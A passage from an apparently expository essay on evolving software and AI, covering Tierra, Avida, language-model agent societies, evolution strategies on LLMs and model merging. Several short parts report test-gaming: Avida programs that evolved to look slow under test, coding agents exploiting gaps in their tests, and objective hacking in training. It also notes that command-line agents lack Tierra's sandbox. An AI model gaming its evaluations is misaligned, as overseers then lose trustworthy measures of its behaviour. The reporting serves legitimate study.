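Nobody had written a reward for parasitism, immunity or cooperation, so Ray was right that free evolution can find things a designer hasn't asked for. (Some later writers call this arrangement, in which whatever spreads and persists wins, the ecosystem scenario, and consider it dangerous when the replicators are AI systems.) But all these inventions are ways of getting copied with less code or on another program's processor, and Tierra gives programs little else to get better at. Its runs tended to settle into communities of short, fast programs whose later changes were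 mostly variations on the same few tricks. Larger creatures appeared, including one with over 23,000 instructions, but they soon died out, and no run produced a burst of new complex forms like the Cambrian explosion.

### Network Tierra

Ray thought Tierra's world was too small and too simple. He believed complexity evolves in communities of many species, which need large spaces made up of partly isolated habitats that differ from each other and change over time. According to a 1994 report from the California Academy of Sciences, he estimated that a single computer able to hold enough complexity would cost $300 million. He proposed using the internet instead because it already had the size and variety.

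*A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) describes the plan, which Ray worked on at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto. Volunteers would run a network version of Tierra on their own computers, and the creatures would travel freely between them. The computers would form a connected region inside the internet, much as web servers form the World Wide Web. In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, Ray (1996) hoped for thousands of participants.

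New instructions let a creature sense conditions on another machine, including how long a message took to get there and back, and copy itself there. Tierra would use only processor time that a computer's owner didn't need, so the supply would vary with people's working hours. Ray thought creatures might evolve to follow the night around the globe. He also made them multi-cellular, meaning that one creature could run several processes at once, with different processes doing different jobs.

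The safeguard was the same as in the original Tierra. Ray had recognised from the start that evolving code written for real processors could turn into computer viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate, so he made his creatures from instructions that only the Tierra software could run. Outside it, he wrote, they would be "nothing more than data on a real computer", no more dangerous than a text file. A creature could travel from one copy of Tierra to another, but it could not read its host's files or run on the host directly. This protection works without anyone having to predict what will evolve, as long as the software that runs the creatures is sound. AI agents with access to a command line have no such barrier unless somebody builds one.

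Ray and his colleague Joseph Hart reported results in 1998. They started with a creature that had two types of cell, one for reproduction and one for gathering information about other machines, and set two milestones. The first was for this division of labor to survive a long period of evolution, which was uncertain because the original Tierra strongly favored discarding code. The second was for the number of cell types to increase. They reached only the first, and the digital Cambrian explosion never happened.

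Network Tierra was the first direct test of evolution over a network. Its outcome counts against the strong form of premise 2, that connecting enough machines is sufficient for complexity to rise. A plausible explanation is that a larger network gave the programs more places to copy themselves and made one new skill useful, choosing where to go, but few others. Exchange between islands helps only if there is a solution that can be assembled from parts found on different islands.

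### Avida and the need for stepping stones

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown built Avida, a descendant of Tierra, at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. As in Tierra, the programs copy themselves and compete for space, but a program that performs a useful calculation gets extra processor time and so reproduces faster. A human decides which calculations to reward, as a breeder decides which traits to select.

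In a 2003 *Nature* paper, the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues used Avida to study how evolution builds a complex ability from simple parts. Their programs could take in pairs of 32-bit numbers but had only one logic instruction, NAND, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 0 where both bits are 1 and 1 everywhere else. A program can compute any other logic function by chaining NANDs. Nine functions earned a reward, and the hardest was EQU, which gives 1 wherever the two bits are the same. Fortuna (2022), *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, gives definitions that can be used to work out all nine for a pair of short numbers.

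| Function | Result for 1100 and 1010 | NANDs needed | Reward (speed multiplied by) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT (first number only) | 0011 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | 0111 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | 1000 | 2 | 4 |
| OR-NOT | 1101 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | 1110 | 3 | 8 |
| AND-NOT | 0100 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | 0001 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | 0110 | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 1001 | 5 | 32 |

The ancestor could only copy itself. With all nine rewards in place, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski's team then ran another 50 populations that were rewarded for EQU but not for the eight simpler functions. None of these evolved EQU, even though they produced more variants because their genomes stayed shorter and their generations faster.

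This result matches the all-ones string example, but in a world where programs copy themselves. Without credit for partial success, extra speed makes very little difference. The intermediate steps don't have to be exactly right, however. Some populations still evolved EQU when any one of the simpler functions was no longer rewarded. Each solution worked differently, and they used from 17 to 43 instructions.

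Lehman and colleagues also report that in two cases, a mutation on the way to EQU halved the program's fitness but set up a later mutation that completed the function. A search that kept only the best program in each generation would have discarded those variants, which is a good argument for keeping an archive.

The experiment partly supports premise 1. Selection built a complex skill that nobody had programmed, but only where simpler skills were rewarded along the way. The simpler relatives of a logic function are easy to list, but nobody has such a list for general intelligence. A list also sets an end point. Once a population in Avida can perform all nine functions, there are no more functions to reward, and it can only get faster at what it already does.

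### What a test leaves open

Rewards and tests also cause problems, because selection favors anything that passes the test, however it does so. Ofria discovered this when he tried to stop programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. He wanted to study how they cope with high mutation rates, separately from any gain in reproduction speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

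Replication rates stayed flat at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved that responded to those numbers by not copying themselves at all, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population. He changed the inputs to match the random ones outside. That helped, but the rates kept rising because some programs now performed the calculation that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed it half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population, instead of relying on a separate test, and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

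These programs, each a few dozen instructions long, evaded the test without any awareness of it. Ofria's filter deleted every improved program whose speed was visible under test, so the improved programs that remained were those whose speed happened not to be visible there. Any fixed test that differs detectably from normal conditions creates the same selection pressure, and coding agents have since found similar gaps in the tests that score them.

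Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, wanted to use real electronics to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. Their software tried different connections between transistors and kept the arrangements whose output came closest to a steady pulse. After many generations it produced a clean signal, but they could find no oscillator in the circuit. According to How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, the signal came from faint radio waves given off by the clocks in nearby computers. The evolved circuit worked as a radio, using the printed tracks on its board as an aerial and amplifying what they picked up.

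The magazine presents the story as a warning that people won't understand a superintelligence designed by evolution. The story shows that evolution can use parts of the surroundings that the experimenters hadn't considered part of the experiment, which makes it hard to draw a reliable boundary around an evolving system. But it is weaker evidence for premise 5 than it seems, because that premise requires systems that change faster than anyone can examine them. Bird and Layzell were able to work out what had happened, after some investigation, because their circuit was small and stayed the same while they examined it.

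Selection can also remove the capacity for further improvement. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting lineages to reach a rate that suited them. Instead, the rate fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that stops mutating does better than its rivals over the next few generations, although it can no longer adapt. The effect disappeared when selection was not restricted to short-term gains. This matters for premise 4, because selection based only on the next score may favor systems that have lost the ability to improve.

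### Societies of language models

Classical digital worlds may stall because they contain so little to work with, and a language model adds much more. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, puts language-model agents into a world where food is scarce. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and lasts at most 3,000 time steps. An agent begins with 50 units of energy, spends some at every step, gains more by eating, and dies when it runs out or after 100 steps. It can also give energy to a neighbour, steal energy from one, or spend energy to have a child.

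Both the agents' personalities and their written notes evolve in this world. A personality is a set of numbers describing traits such as how open or dominant an agent is, which a child inherits with random changes. Agents leave their notes, which the researchers call artifacts, on the grid, where others can read, edit, combine or destroy them, so a note can outlast its writer by many generations. In one run, a few early records of meetings and offers to cooperate grew into a detailed protocol for sharing energy. In another, some agents posted orders to report to a command hub, and others answered with manifestos for freedom.

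The team changed one or more features of the world at a time and ran each version five times. A separate language model then read the logs and scored each note from 0 to 5 for how new it was compared with everything written earlier in the run.

| Version | Average survival (steps) | Notes per agent | Notes with high novelty | Average complexity of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
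| Agents can't read existing notes | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 0.60 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Prompt urges creativity | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | 0.73 |

Agents prompted to be creative wrote constantly, neglected to eat or reproduce, and soon died out. Plenty of food didn't help either, but the agents given it also saw their last 20 steps instead of one, and longer memory alone cut survival to 755 steps. The researchers suspect that the extra text overloaded the model.

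The comparison with unreadable notes is the most useful one for premise 2. Without access to earlier work, agents produced shallow chains of notes, fewer high-novelty notes and less division of labour, so a shared record clearly helps a population build on what it has done. In the standard version, the longest chain in which each note built on an earlier one averaged 175 links, against 102 where food was plentiful. On average across runs, about 41% of the agents in a community read a given note from that community, compared with 6% of agents outside it, so the communities worked rather like islands.

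*TerraLingua* concludes that the system supports open-ended cultural evolution because novelty, long chains and rising complexity occur together. That seems too generous. In every version, most notes scored zero for novelty, and in the standard version only about one in 250 reached even the medium range. A high score doesn't require much, either. "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 because it was the first note of its run, and "I will not be forgotten" got a 4 at step 369. Wikis, protocols and manifestos also appear in the human writing the model trained on, so they may be new only to the grid.

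The runs were also short, given the claim that the process never settles. They were capped at 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifespans, and the standard populations lasted fewer than 17 lifespans on average. Even in the version where agents couldn't read notes, at least one of the five populations died out before the end. The notes could change what agents knew and did, but they couldn't add new materials or tools to the world. They also couldn't make agents more intelligent, because every agent ran on the same model with fixed weights.

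## Evolution strategies: evolving the weights of neural networks

An evolution strategy changes a neural network's weights, which TerraLingua kept fixed. It makes copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy, scores every copy on a task, and shifts the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well. People choose the task and how to score it, much as a breeder chooses which traits to select for.

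In the original version, which the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965, a parent had one offspring and the better of the two survived. In the version that researchers now use on large networks, none of the offspring survive, and the algorithm uses their scores only to choose the direction in which to change the parent's weights.

### Estimating a slope from noise

The direction to move in comes from this formula:

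g = (1/nσ) × Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

- θ is the list of all the network's weights.
- n is the number of noisy copies, and i numbers them from 1 to n.
- εᵢ is the noise for copy i, a list with one random number for each weight. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- σ sets the size of the noise.
- F(θ + σεᵢ) is the score of copy i, its fitness.
- Σ means that the products of score and noise are added up over all the copies.
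- g is an estimate of the score's slope for every weight.

The network then takes a small step uphill, from θ to θ + αg, where α is the step size.

The earlier example of gradient descent had one weight w and a loss of (w − 3)². Negating the loss gives a score to maximise, −(w − 3)², which has a slope of 6 at w = 0. Suppose σ is 0.1 and two copies get noise of +1 and −1. Their weights are 0.1 and −0.1, and their scores are −8.41 and −9.61. Multiplying each score by its noise and adding the results gives −8.41 + 9.61 = 1.2. Dividing by nσ, which is 0.2, gives 6, the same slope that calculus gives. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 0.6, as it did under gradient descent.

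It helped that the two copies had opposite noise. The first copy alone would have given −84.1, which is far off and has the wrong sign. Such errors cancel out over many random copies, but only slowly. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tested every set of noise together with its opposite. Other versions of the method subtract the average score first.

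The formula also works when the score has no useful slope. The number of sums a model gets right, for example, changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. But the average score of all the noisy copies around θ changes smoothly, and g estimates the slope of that average.

### Why machines need to share so little

A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If a group of machines have each other's seeds beforehand, each one can regenerate the noise that the others used, so they only need to exchange scores. Every machine can then compute the same g and make the same update. For a model with 4 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, a full set of slopes takes 8 gigabytes to send, while a score takes about four bytes.

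Salimans's team at OpenAI used this to teach a simulated humanoid to walk. Training took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. The 80 machines ran on an ordinary cloud service without any special network.

This removes one practical obstacle to premise 2, the burden of communication between machines, but it doesn't provide the variety that premise 2 also needs. After each update, all the machines hold the same parent, so they form one large population instead of separate islands. Connecting them speeds up the search but doesn't let it explore several different solutions at once.

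### One score for millions of weights

Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate slopes in a neural network, works backwards from the error to find the slope for every weight in one pass. Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping it reduces the computation per episode by about two thirds, so finding all the slopes takes only about as much computation as two more evaluations.

An evolution strategy gets a single number from each evaluation. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the useful one. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes this problem for language models. With 4 billion weights, the typical angle is about 89.999 degrees. Averaging over n copies helps because the useful part of the estimate stays the same size while the irrelevant part shrinks to about √(d/n) times that size, where d is the number of weights. The two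 parts become equal only when n is about d, so a good estimate for 4 billion weights takes billions of evaluations. Backpropagation produces a better estimate using only as much compute as three evaluations.

That is the worst case. The number of weights can greatly overstate how hard a problem is, as Salimans's team showed with a simple example. One model multiplies its input by a single weight. A second model takes two copies of the same input, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds the results. Its output depends only on the sum of the two weights, so it is no harder to train than the first, provided that the noise and step size are scaled down to match. Difficulty depends on the number of directions in which changing the weights affects the score, which they call the intrinsic dimension.

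The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, compares search methods across every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. Averaged over all those assignments, any two methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well after the same number of tests. A genetic algorithm does only as well as blind guessing on this average, which might seem to make comparisons between search methods pointless.

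But the average includes a vast number of problems that never arise in practice. Each of the 32 five-bit strings from the first section can have a score from 0 to 5, which gives 6³², or about 8 × 10²⁴, possible sets of scores. In nearly all of these, knowing one string's score doesn't help in guessing its neighbours' scores. Counting ones is a rare exception, and so are most tasks for neural networks, where a tiny change in the weights usually changes behaviour only slightly. The theorem does mean that no search method is best for every conceivable problem. It doesn't show whether evolution or backpropagation is better, because it covers only methods that learn from scores alone, and backpropagation also uses the network's internal formula.

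### Games and robots in 2017

The two main early tests compared evolution with reinforcement learning, which normally uses backpropagation. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training makes the more rewarding ones more likely. It has trouble with long tasks because it is hard to tell which of thousands of actions earned the reward. An evolution strategy avoids this problem by scoring the attempt as a whole.

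OpenAI's team trained networks on 51 Atari video games and compared them with A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method. Evolution did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It took about an hour per game on 720 cores, while A3C took a day, but the two used about the same total computation. Evolution needed three to ten times as much play to match A3C's final performance on most games. With a standard network design, random noise sometimes produced players that took the same action whatever was on the screen. The team had to change how the network processed images before the method worked well.

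Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) at Uber AI Labs argued in *Deep Neuroevolution* that an evolution strategy is a gradient method because it approximates the gradient. They tested whether a plain genetic algorithm could also train a large network. In each generation, their algorithm kept the top performers among about 1,000 networks and made new ones by adding noise to the survivors, without recombination. The best network passed unchanged into the next generation. To avoid choosing a network that had just been lucky, the team first tested the top ten on 30 extra games.

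The networks had over 4 million weights, then a record for a simple genetic algorithm. On 13 Atari games, the algorithm beat A3C on six, DQN (an older reinforcement-learning method) on six, and OpenAI's evolution strategy on six. It took about four hours on one desktop computer, while DQN took more than a week. Since each network was a random start followed by a series of random changes, the team could store it as a list of random seeds a few thousand bytes long.

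These results are less impressive than they look, because random search also beat DQN on three of the 13 games and A3C on six. On two games, Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before selection had done much. Some of the games were evidently poor tests of learning. Such and colleagues concluded instead that following the gradient can be a mistake. A maze where heading for the goal led into a dead end gave better evidence for this than the games did. A version of their algorithm that ignored the score and rewarded behaviour unlike anything in its archive solved the maze, while the methods that pursued the score all failed.

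### Language models and populations of 30

Language models have about a thousand times as many weights as these networks, so few people expected evolution strategies to work on them. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used the method to adjust every weight in trained models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights, using just 30 noisy copies per step. Earlier work on much smaller networks had often used 10,000 or more. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, describes this as overturning a long-held assumption.

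The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each copy of the model always gave its most probable answer, so differences in score came from the weights, not from chance. Evolution strategies raised one model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% correct to 60.5%. The best reinforcement-learning result for that model was 32.5%, from a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and backpropagation makes those with above-average scores more likely.

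Evolution did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though the team tuned reinforcement learning's settings separately for each model and used the same settings for every evolution run. Qiu and colleagues also found less hacking of the objective with evolution. They think this is because evolution improves the average score of a neighbourhood of networks, which is harder to exploit than the score of one. Averaging may help against tricks that depend on very exact weights, but evolution can still exploit a flawed test, as Ofria's programs in Avida did.

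A replication at the University of California, Berkeley, was less favorable to evolution strategies. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, using two small models. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The two teams' Countdown scores for the same models suggest why their results differ.

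| Model | Evolution, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO scored far higher in the Berkeley experiments than in the original ones, while evolution's score changed less, and hardly at all for Llama. Evolution's original win was therefore probably due in large part to a weak GRPO baseline, though the two teams may also have run the tests differently. Abdi and colleagues describe evolution as within three or four percentage points of GRPO, which is true of every comparison except Llama on Countdown, where evolution was 22 points behind.

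A third comparison slightly favored evolution. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a newer model with 4 billion weights on four tasks, one at a time. Evolution led GRPO on three of the tasks after 100 steps and on all four after 300, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. On this evidence, neither method is clearly better for training a model in a single skill.

### What the tuned models lose

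Training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at things it already does well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Berkeley team tested a model on an older skill, choosing a sensible ending for a passage, while training it on Countdown. With evolution, the model had almost stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 steps, but the older skill kept declining and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the older skill stayed steady. The team acknowledges that it tested only one model and one older skill.

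Hoy and colleagues looked at forgetting more broadly by training models on the four tasks in turn. With 300 evolution steps per task, performance on the earlier tasks fell sharply. With 100, their main model retained its performance fairly well, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while under GRPO it rose slightly. Its ability to follow instructions improved under evolution and declined under GRPO. Forgetting was worse in a single run on a Llama model, whose Countdown score fell from 37.4% to 20.3% by the end of the sequence under evolution but rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

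Both teams found that evolution moves the weights enormously further. Hoy's team explains this as a random walk. In each step, nearly all the movement is leftover noise that has nothing to do with the task, and it accumulates. After T steps, the expected distance from the starting weights is

α × √(Td/n)

With a step size of 0.00075, 100 steps, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. After 400 steps, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. The formula does not depend on what the model was learning. GRPO had moved the same model only 1.8 after the same number of steps.

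The Berkeley team blames forgetting on these large changes, which also affect nearly all the weights, whereas GRPO leaves most of them almost unchanged. But this link is a correlation, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as an association. Distance alone is a poor measure of the damage. When Hoy's team moved a model step by step in each direction, the GRPO direction harmed general abilities more per unit of distance than the evolution direction did, so evolution does its damage by moving the model much further.

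For premise 1, the forgetting matters more than which method performs best on Countdown. Selecting on one score improved the skill it measured but sometimes weakened skills it didn't measure. Raising general intelligence this way would require a score that covers every skill worth keeping.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, the estimate of the slope is very inaccurate. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that for every unit the model moves in the useful direction, it moves about 15,000 in irrelevant ones. One might guess that the method still works because a few of the 30 copies happen to be better than the parent.

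Dailey and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory as Qiu, checked this by training a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. At first a good share of the copies beat the parent. Partway through, that share fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. This shows that OpenAI's team was wrong to write in 2017 that some copies have to beat the parent for the method to work.

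Suppose the parent solves 60% of the puzzles, and two copies with opposite noise solve 48% and 52%. Both copies are worse than the parent, but a small step towards the second may still be an improvement. In these experiments, the step is about an eleventh of the length of the noise. In billions of dimensions, all random noise has almost exactly the same length, so every copy loses about the same amount from being that far from the parent. Subtracting the average score removes this common loss and leaves the differences due to direction.

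Smaller noise did produce some copies that beat the parent, but training went more slowly. Changes that small affect the score erratically, so the differences between copies are mostly luck. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging all of them, including the failures, so the method depends little on selecting the fittest copy.

The 15,000 units of irrelevant movement don't ruin the model. The leading explanation is that a trained model needs changes in only a few effective directions to learn a new task, and that the score is nearly flat in the others. Hoy's team cites work by Liang and colleagues that found this pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. The team's own measurements also fit, since the weights drifted almost exactly as they would if nearly every direction were flat. In Dailey's analysis, wandering lowers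 the model's score only where the score curves downwards, and averaging more copies reduces the wandering. Once that loss is small, further copies add almost nothing, which happened at around 30 copies in the Sudoku runs.

But a direction can be flat for Sudoku and still affect general knowledge. The same explanation therefore accounts for some of the forgetting, because the score for the new task doesn't keep the weights from moving in directions that affect only the model's other skills.

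Ordinary training seems to make a model easy to improve through random changes to its weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of trained models and looked for copies that were better at a task. Such copies were extremely rare for small models but common for large, well-trained ones. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with school mathematics problems, keeping the best 20 of 300 noisy copies and testing them on new problems. It found real improvements in 12 of 18 models, though on average only a fifth of the selected copies were still better than the original.

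Gan and Isola got their best results by letting the selected copies vote on each answer. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) think the voting explains much of the gain. They added random noise to the model's output scores instead of its weights and did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. A gain from random noise therefore doesn't prove that better models lie all around the original. This doesn't directly undermine evolution strategies, because those end with a single model that answers without a vote.

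If larger models are easier to improve through random changes, that weakly supports premise 4. Dailey's runs are evidence against the premise, since the share of copies that beat the parent fell to zero as training went on. Improving a model on a task seems to use up the easy improvements. None of these experiments showed that tuning a model made it better at producing its successor.

### A million copies and a model from scratch

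Qiu's method is slow with large populations because every copy needs its own full set of noisy weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that generates noise from fewer random numbers. A network stores most of its weights in large tables. Ordinary noise for a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL draws one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and fills in each entry by multiplying its row's number by its column's number.

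All the copies can then share the large calculation with the original weights, and each adds only a small correction. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations. Although each copy's noise is very restricted, the average over many copies isn't. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) independently analysed the method and found that in tables of this width, the restricted noise reduces the estimate's precision by only about 0.1%. Their improved version beat the original in 11 of 14 tests, on models with up to 14 billion weights, and was not significantly worse in any.

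Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to tune a model with 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. The model's score rose from 7% to 33% on a 2025 mathematics competition, but only from 11% to 13% on a harder one. They could not compare EGGROLL with GRPO, which needed too much memory for a model that size.

They also trained a tiny six-layer language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. The model did all its arithmetic in small whole numbers, which is a problem for backpropagation but not for evolution. With 1,048,576 noisy copies per step, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte. A model of similar dimensions but a different design, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58.

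Evolution used about 180 times as many hours of computing as gradient descent to win. The comparison also used a simple form of gradient descent instead of the refined versions developers normally use. For comparison, the small model in Recursive's record reached 0.91, though on different text. Sarkar's team sees a use for the method where data is scarcer than computing power, since a larger population learned more from the same text. That could become important if developers run short of text before chips.

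No published work appears to show evolution training a frontier model from scratch, or even a small model that could compete with ordinary ones. In the successful experiments with billions of weights, evolution adjusted a model that gradient descent had already trained. The explanation for why 30 copies are enough probably doesn't apply to a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything yet and so presumably needs changes in far more directions. Consistent with this, a population of two in the from-scratch experiment learned much less from the same text than the larger populations did, and the best result came from a population of a million.

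## Model merging: breeding new models from trained ones

An evolution strategy works on one parent at a time, so nothing one network learns reaches another. Sharing gains across a population of trained networks requires either replacing weak networks with copies of strong ones or making a new network from parts of several.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained a group of networks in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own settings, such as the step size. From time to time the program compared their scores. It replaced the weights and settings of a lagging network with those of a better one, changed the copied settings at random, and carried on training. The child therefore inherited everything its parent had learned, and only the settings mutated. With enough machines, this takes no longer than training one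 network, and the settings can change during training. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a network that generates human speech.

In a toy problem from Jaderberg and colleagues, two networks are each scored by 1.2 − (a² + b²), and both start with a and b at 0.9. The first network's settings let it shrink only a, and the second's only b, so each gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the second network copies the first once the first has reduced a to zero, and then gets settings that shrink b, it can reach 1.2. But copying replaces both numbers, so the second network loses any progress it had already made on b. Recombination could have kept that progress by taking a from the first network and b from the second.

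### Why relatives can merge and strangers usually can't

The simplest way to recombine two networks is to average them weight by weight:

new weight = λ × (weight in A) + (1 − λ) × (weight in B)

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets A's share. The formula assumes that the same weight does the same job in both networks, which is usually false if they were trained separately.

Suppose two networks have both learned to compute x − y, using two internal units. In the first network, unit 1 passes on x, unit 2 passes on y, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In the second, the units' roles are swapped, so the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. If we average the two networks' weights, each unit passes on (x + y)/2 and the output weights cancel to zero, so the merged network gives 0 for every input. Even a layer of ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and two separate training runs are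 very unlikely to produce the same order.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes two ways to deal with mismatched units when averaging networks. One is to renumber the units of one network to match the other's before averaging. The other is to start from networks that shared the early part of their training, because their units usually still have the same functions. Nearly all merging of language models uses the second method, combining models that different developers have fine-tuned from the same open model for different purposes.

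Models descended from a common ancestor do not always merge well. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found text classifiers fine-tuned for the same task whose averaged weights produced a much worse model. The classifiers fell into clusters, each with a different learned strategy for the task, and merged well only with others in the same cluster.

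Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, separated the effect of mismatched units from that of conflicting behaviour. Averaging two image classifiers trained from different random starts raised the error by about 4 percentage points, and renumbering the units removed nearly all of that increase. Averaging two classifiers that had learned contradictory labels for the same images raised the error by about 50 points, and renumbering didn't help, because one model can't give the same image both labels. Training the networks apart for longer did no harm as long as they had learned nothing contradictory. However, Gilestro used small networks, and other researchers have found that long separate training does make merging harder, so its effect isn't settled.

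### The Japanese mathematics model

Until 2024, people mostly chose merging recipes by intuition. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo used evolutionary search instead. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025. Their main aim was a model that could do mathematics in Japanese. They started with three parent models fine-tuned from the same open model, Mistral 7B: one that was good at Japanese and two that were good at mathematics in English.

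The search evolved recipes for merging the parent models without changing the parents themselves. Each recipe applies to the differences between the parents' weights and Mistral's. It contains two numbers per parent, the share of these differences to keep and how strongly to add them to Mistral's weights, so three parents need only six numbers. The method randomly picks which differences to keep and scales them up to compensate for those it drops. Where the parents have moved a weight in opposite directions, it uses only the changes in the dominant direction.

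An evolution strategy called CMA-ES generated the recipes. It draws a batch from a bell curve, then shifts and reshapes the curve towards the recipes that scored best. Each recipe produced a model without further training. The model's fitness was the share of 1,069 school mathematics problems, translated into Japanese, that it answered with the correct final number and with reasoning in Japanese. After 1,000 trials, the team tested the best recipe on 250 other problems.

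They also tried stacking layers, the stages through which a network passes its data. They laid out the 64 layers of two models in order, repeated the sequence three times, and used evolutionary search to switch each of the 192 positions on or off. They also evolved scaling factors for data passing between layers that aren't normally connected.

| Model | Japanese mathematics (% correct) | General Japanese (average of nine tests) |
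|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, the common ancestor | 2.0 | 55.7 |
| Shisa Gamma, Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath, mathematics parent | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel, mathematics parent | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merged weights, all three parents | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Stacked layers, Abel and Shisa Gamma | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Stacked layers, merged model and Shisa Gamma | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The merged model scored 22 points higher than its best parent and slightly higher than GPT-3.5, which scored 50.4. The last row shows a second-generation model, since one of its parents was also a merged model. It solved only eight more of the 250 problems than that parent, which could be luck, and it was worse at general Japanese.

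The merged model did improve on its parents, but the scoring makes the gain look larger than it is. WizardMath gets 83.2% on the English benchmark from which the Japanese problems came. It scored so badly on the Japanese problems because it misread the Japanese or answered in English. Akiba and colleagues found both failures in the answers of a mathematics parent in a larger version of the experiment. The merged model is therefore much better than any parent at mathematics in Japanese, but there is no sign that it is better at mathematics in general. It also beat all three parents on six of the nine general Japanese tests and fell short of the best parent on the other three.

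The search made a large difference. Merging the same parents by the same method with standard settings gave 35.2%, and an older method gave 4.4%. Fine-tuning a parent on the 1,069 problems reached 43.2% at best. But these results don't show that a search over only six numbers had to be evolutionary. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past trials to pick the next one, finds competitive recipes with far fewer evaluations.

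Adding more parents didn't help either. When the team added eight models for other languages and for medicine, the score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%. Most of the extra variation hindered the search, which counts against premise 2 in this case.

### The Royal Road

Akiba and colleagues crossed the parent models only once or twice. The traditional case for recombination relies on repeated crossing to join small good parts, or "building blocks", into larger ones. John Holland, a founder of the field, proposed that this is why genetic algorithms work, and he later tested the idea with Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest.

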